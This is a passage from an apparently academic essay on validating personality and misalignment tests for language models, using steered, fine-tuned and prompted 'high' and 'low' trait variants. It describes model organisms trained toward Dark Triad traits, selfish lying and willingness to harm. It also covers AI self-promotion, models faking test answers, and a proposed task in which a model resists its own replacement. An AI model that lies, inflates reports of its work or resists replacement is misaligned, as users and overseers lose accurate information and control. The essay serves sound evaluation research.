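which is 0 for no change and 1 for the worst possible result. The overall misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions tracked the average shift well (rank correlation 0.84). But when two fine-tuned models had identical overall rates, their shifts on the behaviour where they differed most were typically 0.28 apart, compared with 0.07 for the same model scored on different samples of questions. So a single general persona that only varies in strength does not fully describe the results, although the profiles did become more alike at high rates. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination once, so they can't say how much the profile would change if they repeated the training.

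The same recipes had very different effects on different models. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the adapter covered fewer parts of the Qwen model. A recipe that makes a good high group from one model may therefore have no effect on another.

### Fifty-six models trained on questionnaires

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used narrow fine-tuning to make high and low variants for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A model organism is a model deliberately given a known behaviour so that researchers can test methods on it. The team made eight variants of each of seven models released in 2024 and 2025, for a total of 56. The seven were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the mini version of each, Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5, and Llama 3.3 70B.

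The training data came from questionnaires written for people. The narcissism set used one statement from each item of the 40-item Narcissistic Personality Inventory. The Machiavellianism set had 36 items from two questionnaires, and the psychopathy set had 64 from one. OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the psychopathy items, so the GPT models were trained on the other 44. A fourth variant, "dark", was trained on all three sets together, about 140 items.

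Each example paired a question about how the model would respond to one statement with the answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree", that gave the higher score for the trait. The narcissistic variant learned to agree that "I think I am a special person" and to disagree that "I am essentially a modest person". Lulla and colleagues altered some items so that half the answers in each set were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree". This was a useful precaution because a model that agreed with everything would not fit the training data. The four low variants trained on the same statements with every answer reversed.

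Lulla and colleagues tested all the variants and the seven unmodified models on the Short Dark Triad, which shares no statements with the training data. They added an empathy questionnaire, moral dilemmas and choices about lying, much as Berg and Lulla did with their steered model. Each model took every test five times. To compare the pattern in the models with the pattern in humans, they also gave the tests to 318 people, who completed some further tasks as well.

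The two questionnaires share no items, which rules out the simplest kind of memorisation. This is weaker evidence that the models acquired a trait, because both questionnaires were written to cover narcissism and ask for agreement with statements about oneself. A model that has learned to agree that "I am an extraordinary person" does not have to generalise far to agree with another statement of self-importance.

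Training also used a system prompt describing the model as "trained to simulate personality profiles for psychological study" and instructing it to reflect the relevant traits. It is unclear whether this prompt was also used during testing. If it was, the scores reflect both the training and the instruction to role-play.

### How specific the training was

If each training set changed only the trait it targeted, Short Dark Triad scores would rise on the matching subscale and stay the same on the others. The table gives the average score on each subscale, from 1 to 5, with the calculated change from the unmodified models in brackets.

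| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |
| All three | 3.99 (+1.26) | 3.76 (+1.11) | 3.57 (+1.41) |

Narcissism training raised narcissism by 1.04 points, but it raised Machiavellianism by 1.08 and psychopathy by 1.20. Machiavellianism training, which used no items from the narcissism inventory, raised narcissism 91 per cent as much as narcissism training did, and it raised psychopathy more than psychopathy training did. Psychopathy training raised narcissism 76 per cent as much as narcissism training did.

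A test of the wrong trait can pass known-groups validation, which is a serious problem. If a researcher tried to validate the psychopathy subscale as a test of narcissism, it would pass, because the narcissistic variants score 1.20 points above the unmodified models on it. The narcissism subscale itself would pass by a smaller margin.

Psychopathy had more room to rise because it started lower. Dividing each change by the distance from the starting score to 5, as Domingues and colleagues do with rates, removes that advantage. After this adjustment, narcissism training still moved the three traits by about the same amount, covering 48 per cent of the available distance on Machiavellianism, 44 per cent on narcissism and 42 per cent on psychopathy (own calculation).

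There is weak evidence of an effect specific to narcissism. Some training sets had stronger effects overall, and some subscales moved more easily. If only those two differences mattered, narcissism training should have raised narcissism by about 0.8 points (own calculation from the three single-trait training sets), but it raised it by 1.04. The narcissism scores of the narcissistic variants had a standard deviation of 0.97, so an excess of 0.2 could easily be noise.

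Lulla and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all three subscales, but these show only that scores differed somewhere among the nine conditions, which included low variants trained to give the opposite answers. A test of specificity would compare how much narcissism and the other traits rose after narcissism training. It would also have to treat the seven original models as the sample, because five runs of one model are not five independent models.

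### Empathy, dilemmas and lies

The other instruments are more likely to distinguish the variants. The callousness row uses the empathy questionnaire's scale of pleasure in other people's suffering, where a lower score means more callous.

| Measure | Unmodified | Machiavellianism training | Narcissism training | Psychopathy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
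| Callousness (1–5, lower is more callous) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Harm endorsed for a small benefit (%) | 22.3 | 54.0 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| Harm endorsed for a large benefit (%) | 49.6 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Honest choices that help the other person (out of 3) | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 |

Different variants changed the most on different measures, which suggests that training did more than make the models more or less antisocial. The Machiavellian variants were the most callous and the most willing to do harm, while the narcissistic ones lied the most and claimed the most cognitive empathy, the ability to detect and understand what others feel. Lulla and colleagues see the same pattern in their human sample, where cognitive empathy and selfish lies predicted narcissism, and willingness to do harm for a large benefit predicted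 Machiavellianism.

The human evidence in that comparison is weak for narcissism. Lulla and colleagues tested their statistical model on people it had not been fitted to, and its predictions of narcissism had an average R² of −0.09, which is worse than guessing the sample average for everyone. The average R² was 0.26 for Machiavellianism and 0.54 for psychopathy. The resemblance between narcissistic language models and narcissistic people therefore rests on human correlations that may not hold in another sample.

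The rise in cognitive empathy also has a simpler explanation. One of the 40 narcissism training items is "People are sometimes hard to understand", and the training answer was "strongly disagree". The variants had learned to claim that they understand people, which is close to the content of the cognitive empathy items. A model trained to overstate its abilities might also overstate this one, and a self-report questionnaire cannot show whether the model understands people better or only claims to.

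Other training items are just as close to the tests. The Machiavellian variants learned to disagree that "There is no excuse for lying to someone else", and the psychopathic ones learned to disagree that "I feel so sorry when I see a homeless person". Lulla and colleagues stress that the data contained no explicit instructions to deceive, endorse harm or reject empathy, but these items make the changes in lying and empathy less surprising, though the models still had to apply an opinion about lying to a particular choice.

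A model that answered the questions about lying at random would average 1.5 out of 3 in both rows. The narcissistic variants moved towards that figure on honest choices and just past it on selfish lies. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that their variants overfitted to short answers and followed instructions poorly, so some of the apparent dishonesty may be guessing. Guessing cannot explain the answers to the large-benefit dilemmas, where the unmodified models were already near 50 per cent and the variants rose to about 70 per cent.

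The variants answered all of these tests with a number or a choice between two options, and never had to hold a conversation. The results therefore give no direct evidence that a narcissistic variant would talk down to users or promote itself while helping with an essay. Given the overfitting, it might not even write a usable essay. That makes these variants a doubtful criterion group for an instrument based on conversations.

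### A shared dark core or a general antisocial persona

Lulla and colleagues see the overlap between the traits as a point in favour of their variants. Psychologists have long found that narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlate in people, and some attribute this to a "dark core", a tendency to pursue one's own interests while disregarding or even welcoming harm to others. If the traits share a core in humans, and a language model has learned about people from human text, training it on one trait should also bring out the others. In Lulla and colleagues' human sample, Machiavellianism and psychopathy were more closely related to each other than to narcissism, and training a model on either of those two changed the other more than it changed narcissism.

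A competing explanation is that the models learned from the questionnaires to answer as a generally bad person would. The extreme answers to all three sets of items describe somebody unpleasant, and Nadaf's results suggest that a model may already have a representation of such a character. If so, the three training sets are largely interchangeable, and "narcissistic" describes the questionnaire used in training rather than what the model learned. The two explanations overlap, since a dark core could itself be a kind of antisocial persona, but they differ in how much of each individual trait the training would have added to that core.

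Human data count somewhat against the first reading, because the models' traits moved together more than a moderate human correlation would predict. Suppose narcissism and psychopathy have a correlation of 0.4 in people. A group chosen for being one standard deviation above average in narcissism would be expected to average only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy. But narcissism training moved the models' psychopathy scores slightly further than their narcissism scores. That is more spillover than the human overlap accounts for, unless people's psychopathy scores are much more spread out than their narcissism scores. Lulla and colleagues could check this with data from their 318 participants by expressing the models' changes in human standard deviations and comparing them with the human correlations.

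The most direct experiment would be to train models on antisocial material with no narcissistic content, such as bad medical advice or insecure code, and give them the Short Dark Triad. If narcissism rose by about a point, as it did after narcissism training, the general persona would be enough to explain the rise. If callousness and harm rose but narcissism did not, the models must have learned something specific from the narcissism items. Domingues and colleagues have 104 suitable fine-tuned models, but narcissism is not among the eight behaviours they scored.

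Researchers could also separate the narcissism inventory's confident items, such as "I am assertive", from its exploitative ones, such as "I find it easy to manipulate people". If training on the confident items alone raised narcissism and left psychopathy unchanged, the spillover would come from the exploitative items, and researchers could avoid it by leaving those out. That result would be especially useful for self-promotion, which need not involve ill will. If the confident items raised psychopathy too, even carefully chosen training data might not produce a group that is high in only one trait.

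As a further check on open-weight models such as Llama, a researcher could use Nadaf's method to remove the general persona from the activations during narcissism training and see whether narcissism still rises. If it does, that would be good evidence of a specific trait. If it doesn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because in Nadaf's experiment the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

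### The low variants

Reversing the answers lowered scores, as intended. The four kinds of low variant together averaged 1.89 on the full Short Dark Triad, compared with a reported 2.73 for the unmodified models, and scored lower on every subscale. By contrast, Berg and Lulla's attempt to steer a model toward lower scores had raised its narcissism score.

The fall is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The 2.73 given for the whole questionnaire and its standard deviation of 0.29 are identical to the unmodified models' figures for Machiavellianism alone. Averaging the unmodified models' three subscale scores gives 2.51, which would make the fall 0.62 points instead of 0.84. Because the 1.89 combines all four kinds of low variant, it doesn't show whether the variants trained against narcissism fell furthest on narcissism.

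The high and low variants were trained on the same statements in the same format, so a difference between them cannot come from the format alone. A difference between either variant and the unmodified model could. Reversing the answers does not produce a healthy model, however. The low-narcissism variants learned to strongly disagree with "I am assertive" and "I like to take responsibility for making decisions", and to strongly agree that compliments embarrass them. A test could therefore separate them from the narcissistic variants by detecting self-effacement and boasting, and still fail to distinguish an entitled assistant from a merely confident one.

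## Groups made by instruction, and an unmodified model that already shows the trait

The cheapest way to make a high variant is with a system prompt, such as "You regard your own work as exceptional and say so whenever you can". This needs no training data or access to the weights or activations, so it also works on models that companies offer only through a paid interface. One experiment described below, with five prompted variants and ten scenarios for each, cost $1.47.

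Prompting is a useful comparison for steering and fine-tuning because it disturbs the model little, and deleting the instruction restores the original model exactly. *Your model organisms might be fried*, an informal research note, raises the concern that researchers who train a behaviour into a model may unknowingly damage it in other ways. If a steered or fine-tuned variant writes worse text than a prompted variant with the same trait score, the technique is a more likely cause than the trait. Berg and Lulla's variants do not allow this comparison because the prompted one scored far higher than the steered ones.

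The drawback of instruction is that the model reads the instruction and the test question in the same text. A model told that its work is exceptional can agree with "I am an extraordinary person" by matching the two sentences. Tests based on conversations largely avoid this problem because they score what the model does with a task and don't need to include questions about the model itself.

### Ten quirks and one failed separation

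In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that builds a conversational test from a written description of a behaviour. A language model expands the description, invents scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, and plays the user in conversations with the model under test. A judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

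In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) had no independent measure of how often any model shows a given behaviour, so they validated the tool with groups they made themselves. They took ten quirks from *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an earlier Anthropic project, and wrote a system prompt for each. The quirks included flattery, deferring to users, treating inanimate objects as if they had moral worth, and self-promotion. For each quirk they ran 50 conversations with a Claude model given the prompt and 50 with the same model without it, and did this three times. They hid the prompt from the models that ran and judged the conversations.

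For nine quirks, the prompted variant scored clearly higher. In Anthropic's chart, the rate for defending objects rose from near zero to about 70 per cent, and the rate for deferring to users rose from about zero to 44 per cent. For self-promotion, the unprompted model scored about 65 per cent and the prompted variant about 57 per cent. Both self-promotion figures come from runs in which Bloom also received example transcripts from the prompted variant, yet that variant still did not score higher. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts themselves and found that the unprompted model did promote itself about as often as the model told to do so.

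With 150 conversations on each side, the difference of eight points has a standard error of about six (own calculation), so it could easily be chance. By the same calculation, the prompt is unlikely to have raised self-promotion by more than a few points. Because Bloom writes its scenarios to bring out the behaviour, the 65 per cent figure does not show how often Claude promotes itself in ordinary conversations.

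Two features of the design made the nine successes easier. First, Gupta and colleagues gave each variant the same description that Bloom used to build the test. The result therefore shows that Bloom can detect a model obeying a description, but not that the description captures the trait. Second, they normally used Claude Sonnet 4 as the comparison model, but switched to Sonnet 3.7 for any quirk they already knew Sonnet 4 had. This was a sensible precaution, but it did not catch self-promotion.

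### Why a separation can fail

If a test fails to separate a high variant from the unmodified model, the test may be weak, the instruction may have failed to produce the trait, or the unmodified model may already have had it. Only the first explanation counts against the test, and the two scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The Bloom experiments include a clear case of a weak instrument. Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios and the judge the same and changed only the model that played the user. They tested a quirk they call increasing pep, in which the tested model grows more cheerful as the conversation goes on. With most of the models they tried as the user, the gap between the prompted and unprompted versions was about six points, but with GPT-5 it was about one. The high group and the comparison group were the same throughout, so the smaller gap must have come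 from the way GPT-5 ran the conversations.

Gupta and colleagues attribute the lack of a detectable gap in self-promotion to the comparison model, which already had the behaviour. The judge's agreement with human scores gives this explanation some support. On 40 transcripts that they had scored by hand, some of them about self-promotion, the best judge model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores.

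The high starting rate explains only part of the result, because 65 per cent leaves plenty of room to rise. According to Bloom's own summary of those runs, the unprompted model also flattered users a good deal, yet the flattery prompt still took the rate close to 100 per cent. An equally effective self-promotion prompt would have produced a gap here too, so the induction probably failed as well. The wording may be one reason. Meridian Labs, which publishes a later version of Bloom, defines the quirk as "a subtle bias towards self-promotion when summarizing or presenting information". If the 2025 prompt was similar, a model that followed it faithfully would have promoted itself only mildly, and mild cases can fall below the threshold of 7. An earlier Anthropic evaluation tool also struggled to evaluate some subtle quirks, including self-promotion, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils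 auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

The scenarios may have contributed too. Bloom's summary describes the prompted variant as promoting itself "when directly prompted to compare itself to human alternatives", and its summary for the unprompted model is much the same. Almost any model will mention its strengths if a user asks whether it could do a job better than a human analyst, so such a question cannot distinguish a model that praises itself only when asked from one that adds self-praise to a summary of someone else's report. The scenarios could have been a poor test of the quirk even if the judge and the human readers were right about every transcript.

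Emotional support provides a cleaner example of a comparison model that already has the trait. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored how well models hold back advice when a user only wants to be heard, then told them to reflect the user's feelings and not to advise unless asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points on a ten-point scale, but GPT-4.1's rose by only 0.75 because it already held back by default. A researcher who had validated the scale on GPT-4.1 alone might have wrongly concluded that the scale was insensitive. GPT-5's rise was smaller, at 1.67 and 1.50 points, when scored by two judge models from other companies.

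### Making a low variant as well

A low variant can help to choose between the explanations. Suppose Gupta and colleagues had also told a copy of Claude never to promote itself, and its rate had been 10 per cent, compared with 65 for the unprompted model and 57 for the high variant. That result would show that Bloom can detect less self-promotion, and it would make the unprompted model's high rate more credible. If the low variant had also scored about 60, a fault in Bloom would be the most likely explanation, because two opposite instructions are unlikely both to fail.

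As with steering, instructing a model to show less of a trait works only if the unmodified model already shows enough of it. Without prompting, the Claude models promoted themselves often enough to allow a large decrease, but they hardly ever defended objects, so that behavior could barely decrease.

How a low variant should behave is also unclear. A model told never to promote itself may belittle itself, as Lulla and colleagues' low-narcissism variants learned to do. It may also avoid the subject or refuse the task.

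Huang and colleagues found out what a refusing variant does to a validation. They used system prompts to make five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- an ideal supporter, told to do well on every scale
- a sycophant, who agreed with everything and gave advice on every turn
- a flat, encyclopedic informant
- an adviser who always replied with a numbered list of steps
- a refuser, who always declined and named two helplines

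Each variant had ten conversations with a simulated user, and an unprompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the conversations on seven scales. The ideal supporter scored highest on all seven, which Huang and colleagues call nearly tautological. They put more weight on 16 predictions about which of two variants would score higher on a given scale. Thirteen were right, and the three wrong ones all involved the refuser.

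The refuser scored 2.0 out of 10 for holding back advice, even though it never gives any. This was slightly below the adviser's 2.4 and far below the ideal supporter's 9.7. The scoring instructions penalise offering solutions to somebody who is venting, and the judge apparently counted the refuser's standard referral as a solution. Huang and colleagues count this result in the instrument's favour because it distinguished warm restraint from deflection. They may be right, but they reached this interpretation after seeing the scores and had not registered their predictions in advance. The prediction cannot test the instrument if a high score and a low score would both count as support.

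The thirteen hits show that the instrument can distinguish very different styles of reply. However, several of them only required the refuser and the flat informant to score poorly for recognising feelings, remembering what the user had said and following changes of mood. A judge with only a general impression of warmth would have got those right. The flat informant's scores of 2.4 for recognising feelings and 8.5 for handling safety do suggest finer discrimination. The sycophant scored 7.0 for holding back advice even though its prompt called for advice on every turn, so either it ignored that part of the prompt or the judge overlooked the advice.

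The refuser scored between 1.1 and 2.1 on every scale for which Huang and colleagues quote a figure. Using it as the low group in known-groups validation would have made almost any of those scales look valid, including ones that measure only whether the model engages with the user.

Even a good low variant is only low relative to the others, because no score marks the absence of the trait. Some tasks come close to having such a score. Bloom also measures self-preferential bias by asking a model to pick the best of several items and telling it that one is its own. With four items of equal quality, a model with no preference would pick its own a quarter of the time. But the rate can fall for other reasons. When Gupta and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer, it chose its own item less often, mostly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge that item, not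 because it spread its choices more evenly over the others.

Self-promotion in conversation lacks even this reference point. A model with no self-promotion might make only accurate claims about its abilities, or it might never mention them. The writer of a prompt for a low variant has to choose between the two, and the choice affects which instruments will pass.

### Scores that move as instructed

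In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) asked models to show more or less of each trait, at different strengths. They used 15 scales, on subjects such as depression, anger and low self-esteem, from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire of 567 true-or-false statements. They took 100 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a vegetarian who likes swimming and works in advertising, and added a passage about one trait to each. For depression, the negative version described the person as positive, the weak version as passive, and the strong version as having a low opinion of their own abilities and prospects.

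In large Qwen-2 and Llama 3 models trained to follow instructions, the strong version raised the matching scale in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, and the negative version lowered it in 95 to 97 per cent. Smaller models were about two points less accurate. Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that the MMPI is "a valid tool for assessing personality traits in large language models".

Their results show only that the models understood the descriptions and the statements, and that the statements on each scale concern roughly what its name suggests. The model had to continue a text in which the imaginary person looks back over their test answers. If the text has just described somebody with no hope of success, marking a gloomy statement as true takes only reading comprehension. That is still worth checking, and not every model managed it. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96 per cent of the time, and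 Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded it. But the accuracy figures cover only the scale that matched each description, so they would be the same if the passage about depression had raised anxiety and anger scores just as much.

The experiment also does not show what a score means for a model without an added description. Vasiliuk and colleagues write that language models lack intrinsic psychological traits. This is hard to reconcile with calling the test valid, because on the causal account of Borsboom and colleagues, a test cannot measure an attribute that does not exist. Vasiliuk and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how a model should answer. Their norms do not provide one, since a score of 50 is the average over 41 models in a pool that included answers from personas told to be depressed, anxious or angry.

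They also report that answers within each scale were about as consistent as people's, with a Cronbach's alpha of around 0.8 for most models. This adds little evidence of validity. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a framework for checking simulated survey respondents, points out that reliability does not by itself establish validity. If one sentence about depression influenced every answer on the depression scale, those answers would agree with each other.

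### People and models told to fake

Psychologists also give people instructions of this kind, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the results. The forensic psychologist Richard Rogers distinguishes two ways of studying people who feign a disorder. In a simulation design, the researcher asks some healthy volunteers to feign the disorder and others to answer honestly, then compares both groups with genuine patients. In a known-groups design, the researcher compares genuine patients with people who have feigned the disorder in real life, for instance to influence a court. Clinicians identify these people using evidence other than the test. In a simulation, the researcher knows who is feigning, but volunteers with nothing at stake may feign differently from defendants. A known-groups design includes real feigners, but the clinicians may misclassify some of them.

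Under either design, researchers do not count a person who feigns depression as a case of depression. If feigners score as high as patients, the researcher concludes that the scale is easy to fake and looks for another that can tell the two groups apart. The MMPI has scales for this purpose, including one that counts symptoms people rarely report. The prompted personas in MindShift correspond to the volunteers told to feign, and their scores shifted as feigners' scores would. Vasiliuk and colleagues treat this shift as evidence that the test is valid, though a forensic psychologist might treat it as evidence that the test can be faked.

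The experiment with models also has no counterpart to the genuine patients, so researchers cannot check whether a prompted variant answers like a model that really has the trait or like a caricature of one.

In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) applied the faking experiment to the Dark Triad. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, about 1,000 everyday situations for each trait. Each situation had four possible responses, two typical of people high in the trait and two typical of people low in it. The score was the percentage of high-trait responses.

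At first the researchers changed only the setting. Most models scored lower for narcissism and Machiavellianism when the prompt presented the test as part of an application to a psychological treatment centre. Most scored higher when the prompt described a job leading a restructuring that would hurt employees. Neither prompt told the models how to answer. Even the baseline had a prompt, which said that the answers were private and that nobody would judge them. An "unmodified" model's score therefore depends partly on the setting, and variants are high or low relative to that setting.

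Popa and colleagues then explicitly told the models to fake. When they asked for a "ruthless strategic profile" in the restructuring job, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The prompt called for decisions that harm employees but did not mention grandiosity, entitlement or admiration. A researcher could still have used the result to validate the narcissism scale, because the group told to be ruthless scored far above the baseline.

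The problem is clearer with the legal version of the prompt. Models instructed to simulate severe psychological deficits to avoid prison also scored higher on the Dark Triad, though the rise was smaller. Seeming mentally impaired has no obvious connection to narcissism. Some of that rise may come from erratic answers, since a model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, well above a low baseline. But random answers cannot explain the rises of more than 70 points.

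The study also had the usual problems at both ends of the scale. Several models already had psychopathy scores near zero, so telling them that a treatment centre was assessing them could hardly lower the scores further. At the high end, 37 to 61 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers were missing under the explicit instructions, mainly in the legal setting, probably because of its safety training. Its scores rose steeply, but they are based only on the situations it answered.

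### Having a trait and performing it

A trait test is supposed to measure a model's default behaviour, but experiments on faking suggest that a prompted variant only acts out the trait. The behaviour stops when the researcher deletes the prompt, and a different prompt can produce the opposite behaviour from the same weights. Huang and colleagues draw a similar distinction for GPT-5, whose higher score under instruction showed that it could hold back advice but did not do so by default.

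Fine-tuning puts a behaviour in the model's weights, so no prompt has to ask for it, but the model may still be playing a part. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, describes training Llama 3.3 70B "to roleplay as a fictitious model" with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including self-promotion.

There is a good case that the difference does not matter for a behavioural test. A test of self-promotion should respond to self-promotion, and an inflated account of the model's work misleads a user equally whether it comes from a prompt, a training run or the original developer. Companies also run chatbots under system prompts, so people will want to test prompted models. If a trait is a disposition that shows across many situations, a prompted model that promotes itself across many situations has the trait while the prompt is in place. On this view, Bloom's nine separations are sound evidence that it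 detects the behaviours described, because the judge had only the conversation from which to score the model's behaviour.

The argument does not extend to questionnaires, where the prompt can supply the answers without changing anything else the model does. It also assumes that the instructed behaviour resembles the trait as it would occur without a prompt. A model told to boast may do so in every reply, whereas an ordinary model might promote itself only when a user criticises its work or is deciding between two products. A test that easily detects boasting in the instructed model could therefore miss it in the ordinary one.

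Situations that the prompt does not describe are therefore the most informative. Suppose a researcher tells a model to praise its own summaries. If the model also takes credit for a user's idea, or talks down a competitor's product, the prompt has produced something broad enough to call a trait. If it does neither, a test that picks out this model has detected only its habit of praising its summaries.

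## Checking that a variant has the trait without using the test itself

A researcher who calls a variant high in entitlement needs evidence from a source other than the test being validated. Psychologists call such evidence a manipulation check. In the Geneva clinic, the blind diagnostic interviews served the same purpose.

If a researcher chooses the high and low variants by their scores on the test being validated, the two will almost certainly score differently, even if they have the trait equally. Suppose 20 variants are equally entitled but differ in how readily they agree with statements, which gives their questionnaire scores a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the researcher uses the top scorer as the high variant and the bottom scorer as the low one, their scores will be about 1.1 points apart on average (own calculation). Repeating the questionnaire would not reveal the mistake,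 because the variants would still differ in how readily they agree.

### What a check can share with the test

A check is less useful when it overlaps with the test, because both can be wrong in the same way. It is also less useful when it overlaps with the material used to make the variant, because it may detect that material instead of the trait. In both cases, the kinds of overlap that matter are, roughly from most to least serious, shared items, a shared trait description, a shared judge model and a shared response format.

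A variant trained to agree that it deserves special treatment will agree again when a check repeats the statement, whatever else it has learned. Researchers can avoid this by checking with items that were not used to create the variant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used 20 questions to build each vector and 20 different ones to evaluate it, and Lulla and colleagues tested their variants on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training data.

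New items can still come from the same description of the trait. If the description calls an entitled assistant "demanding and dismissive", and the researcher uses it to write both the training examples and the judge's scoring instructions, a variant that has only become rude would pass the check. Gupta and colleagues' validation of Bloom had this overlap, since one description supplied both the variant's instructions and the test. A better check would come from someone who has a general definition of entitlement but has not seen the training material.

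The check can also depend on the manipulation if both use the same judge model or related ones. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and marking of short answers, kept a response for building a persona vector only if GPT-4.1-mini scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The vector therefore partly reflects how GPT-4.1-mini scores the trait, so that model is a poor choice for checking the steered variant. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a judge may give inflated scores to a model trained on data written by a related language model. Researchers can look for this inflation by having an unrelated judge of similar ability score the same responses.

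Using a different judge model does not remove tendencies that judge models share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, no judge scored models from its own company, but the judges' ratings of wordiness still correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. For responsiveness, which covers engaging with users and adapting to them, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. That difference is based on 25 models and was barely statistically significant, but it is a good reason to include human raters.

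A shared response format can have large effects on scores. The same study gave the models statements to agree with and multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (mean correlation −0.07). Scores from two questionnaires in the same format can therefore agree even when they reveal little about behaviour. Jung and colleagues found that models' scores for sexism and racism correlated at 0.47, about as theory predicts, although neither score matched behaviour on practical tasks. A researcher who used one of those questionnaires to check the other would have been falsely reassured.

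### Probes built from the steering vector

Researchers can also look for a trait inside the model with a probe, which computes a score from the activations instead of the text. A simple probe measures how far an activation h extends along a direction w of length one:

score = w · h.

If the researcher makes w by scaling the steering vector v to length one, the score after steering is

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α‖v‖,

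where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The increase depends only on the steering coefficient and the length of the vector. With the earlier two-number example, where v is (2, −1) and h is (2, 2), steering at α = 1 raises the score from 0.89 to 3.13. A random vector of the same length would raise the score of its own probe by exactly as much, so the rise says nothing about entitlement.

Training a new probe on the same examples is not much better. The increase is then α(w · v), which is zero only if w and v are at right angles, and a probe trained to separate the same responses will probably point in a similar direction to v. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the weights of trained probes as steering vectors, and these worked about as well as vectors made by subtracting means.

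*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows how far behaviour can depart from a probe's reading. When the model was playing an evil persona, steering along one direction raised its judged evilness from 3.14 to 4.9, but when it was playing its usual assistant, evilness stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every coefficient. At the layer where the researchers added the vector, the reading of a probe along that direction would have risen by the same amount in both cases for a given coefficient. Because the effect on behaviour depended on the persona, a check should use the same system prompt as the test.

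A probe is more informative about a fine-tuned or prompted variant than about a steered one, because nobody has added the probe's direction to the activations. Researchers still need behavioural evidence that the direction corresponds to entitlement.

### A worked check for entitlement

Suppose the test being validated is an agree-disagree questionnaire, and the researcher made the high and low variants by fine-tuning on replies to users who correct the model. The check should then avoid both questionnaires and corrections. It should use tasks that let the model act entitled without asking it to, as the behavioural prompts in the LLM-native study do. For example, the model could have to divide credit for joint work or respond to being replaced.

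The credit task begins with a fixed transcript in which a user and the model write a grant report. The user supplies the data, the argument and three of the four sections, and the model drafts the fourth. The user then asks for a short acknowledgements paragraph. An entitled reply might claim equal authorship, play down the user's part, or make further help conditional on credit. In another version, the model drafts three sections and the user drafts one. An accurate model should claim more credit in this version, while an entitled one should claim more than its share in both. Raters do not have to guess a fair share because the transcript shows who did what.

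In the replacement task, the user announces halfway through a project that another assistant will take over, and asks for a handover note. An entitled model might demand a justification, insist that it has earned the right to finish, or leave out information its successor needs. Pointing out that the switch will take extra time would not count as entitlement, because it could be useful advice. Some models may object to everything, so the researcher also runs a version in which the user is replacing a human proofreader. Only objections that the model raises to its own replacement, and not to the proofreader's, suggest entitlement.

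Claiming too much credit could equally be a sign of self-promotion, so raters should score self-promotion separately from the target trait. They should see the replies in random order, without system prompts or any sign of which variant wrote them. The judge model should come from a different family from both the original model and the model that wrote the training data. Raters should also score coherence, because they may recognise a variant by its damaged text, and their scoring would then no longer be blind. Banayeeanzade and colleagues excluded steering methods whose text averaged below 4 out of 5 for fluency.

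A researcher can also count how many of the necessary facts the handover note contains. Counts avoid some of the problems with judges, but they can also be invalid. In the LLM-native study, the researcher expected the number of refusal phrases in a model's answers to correlate positively with how guarded people thought the model was, but the correlation was −0.42.

Checking a variant with human ratings takes many ratings. In that study, 151 people gave a median of 37 ratings per model, and the reliability of the averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.62 across the five traits. I calculate, using the standard formula for adding more ratings, that raising the middle value of 0.47 to 0.80 would take about 170 ratings per model. High and low variants should differ more than ordinary models do, so fewer ratings might be enough, but having ten people read a handful of replies would not be.

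The check and the questionnaire must run in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a task and then gave them the task. For sycophancy, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47 in the same conversation and at −0.07 in separate ones. The models' earlier answers had apparently influenced what they did next. If a variant fills in an entitlement questionnaire and then divides the credit in the same conversation, the way it divides the credit may only reflect its earlier answers.

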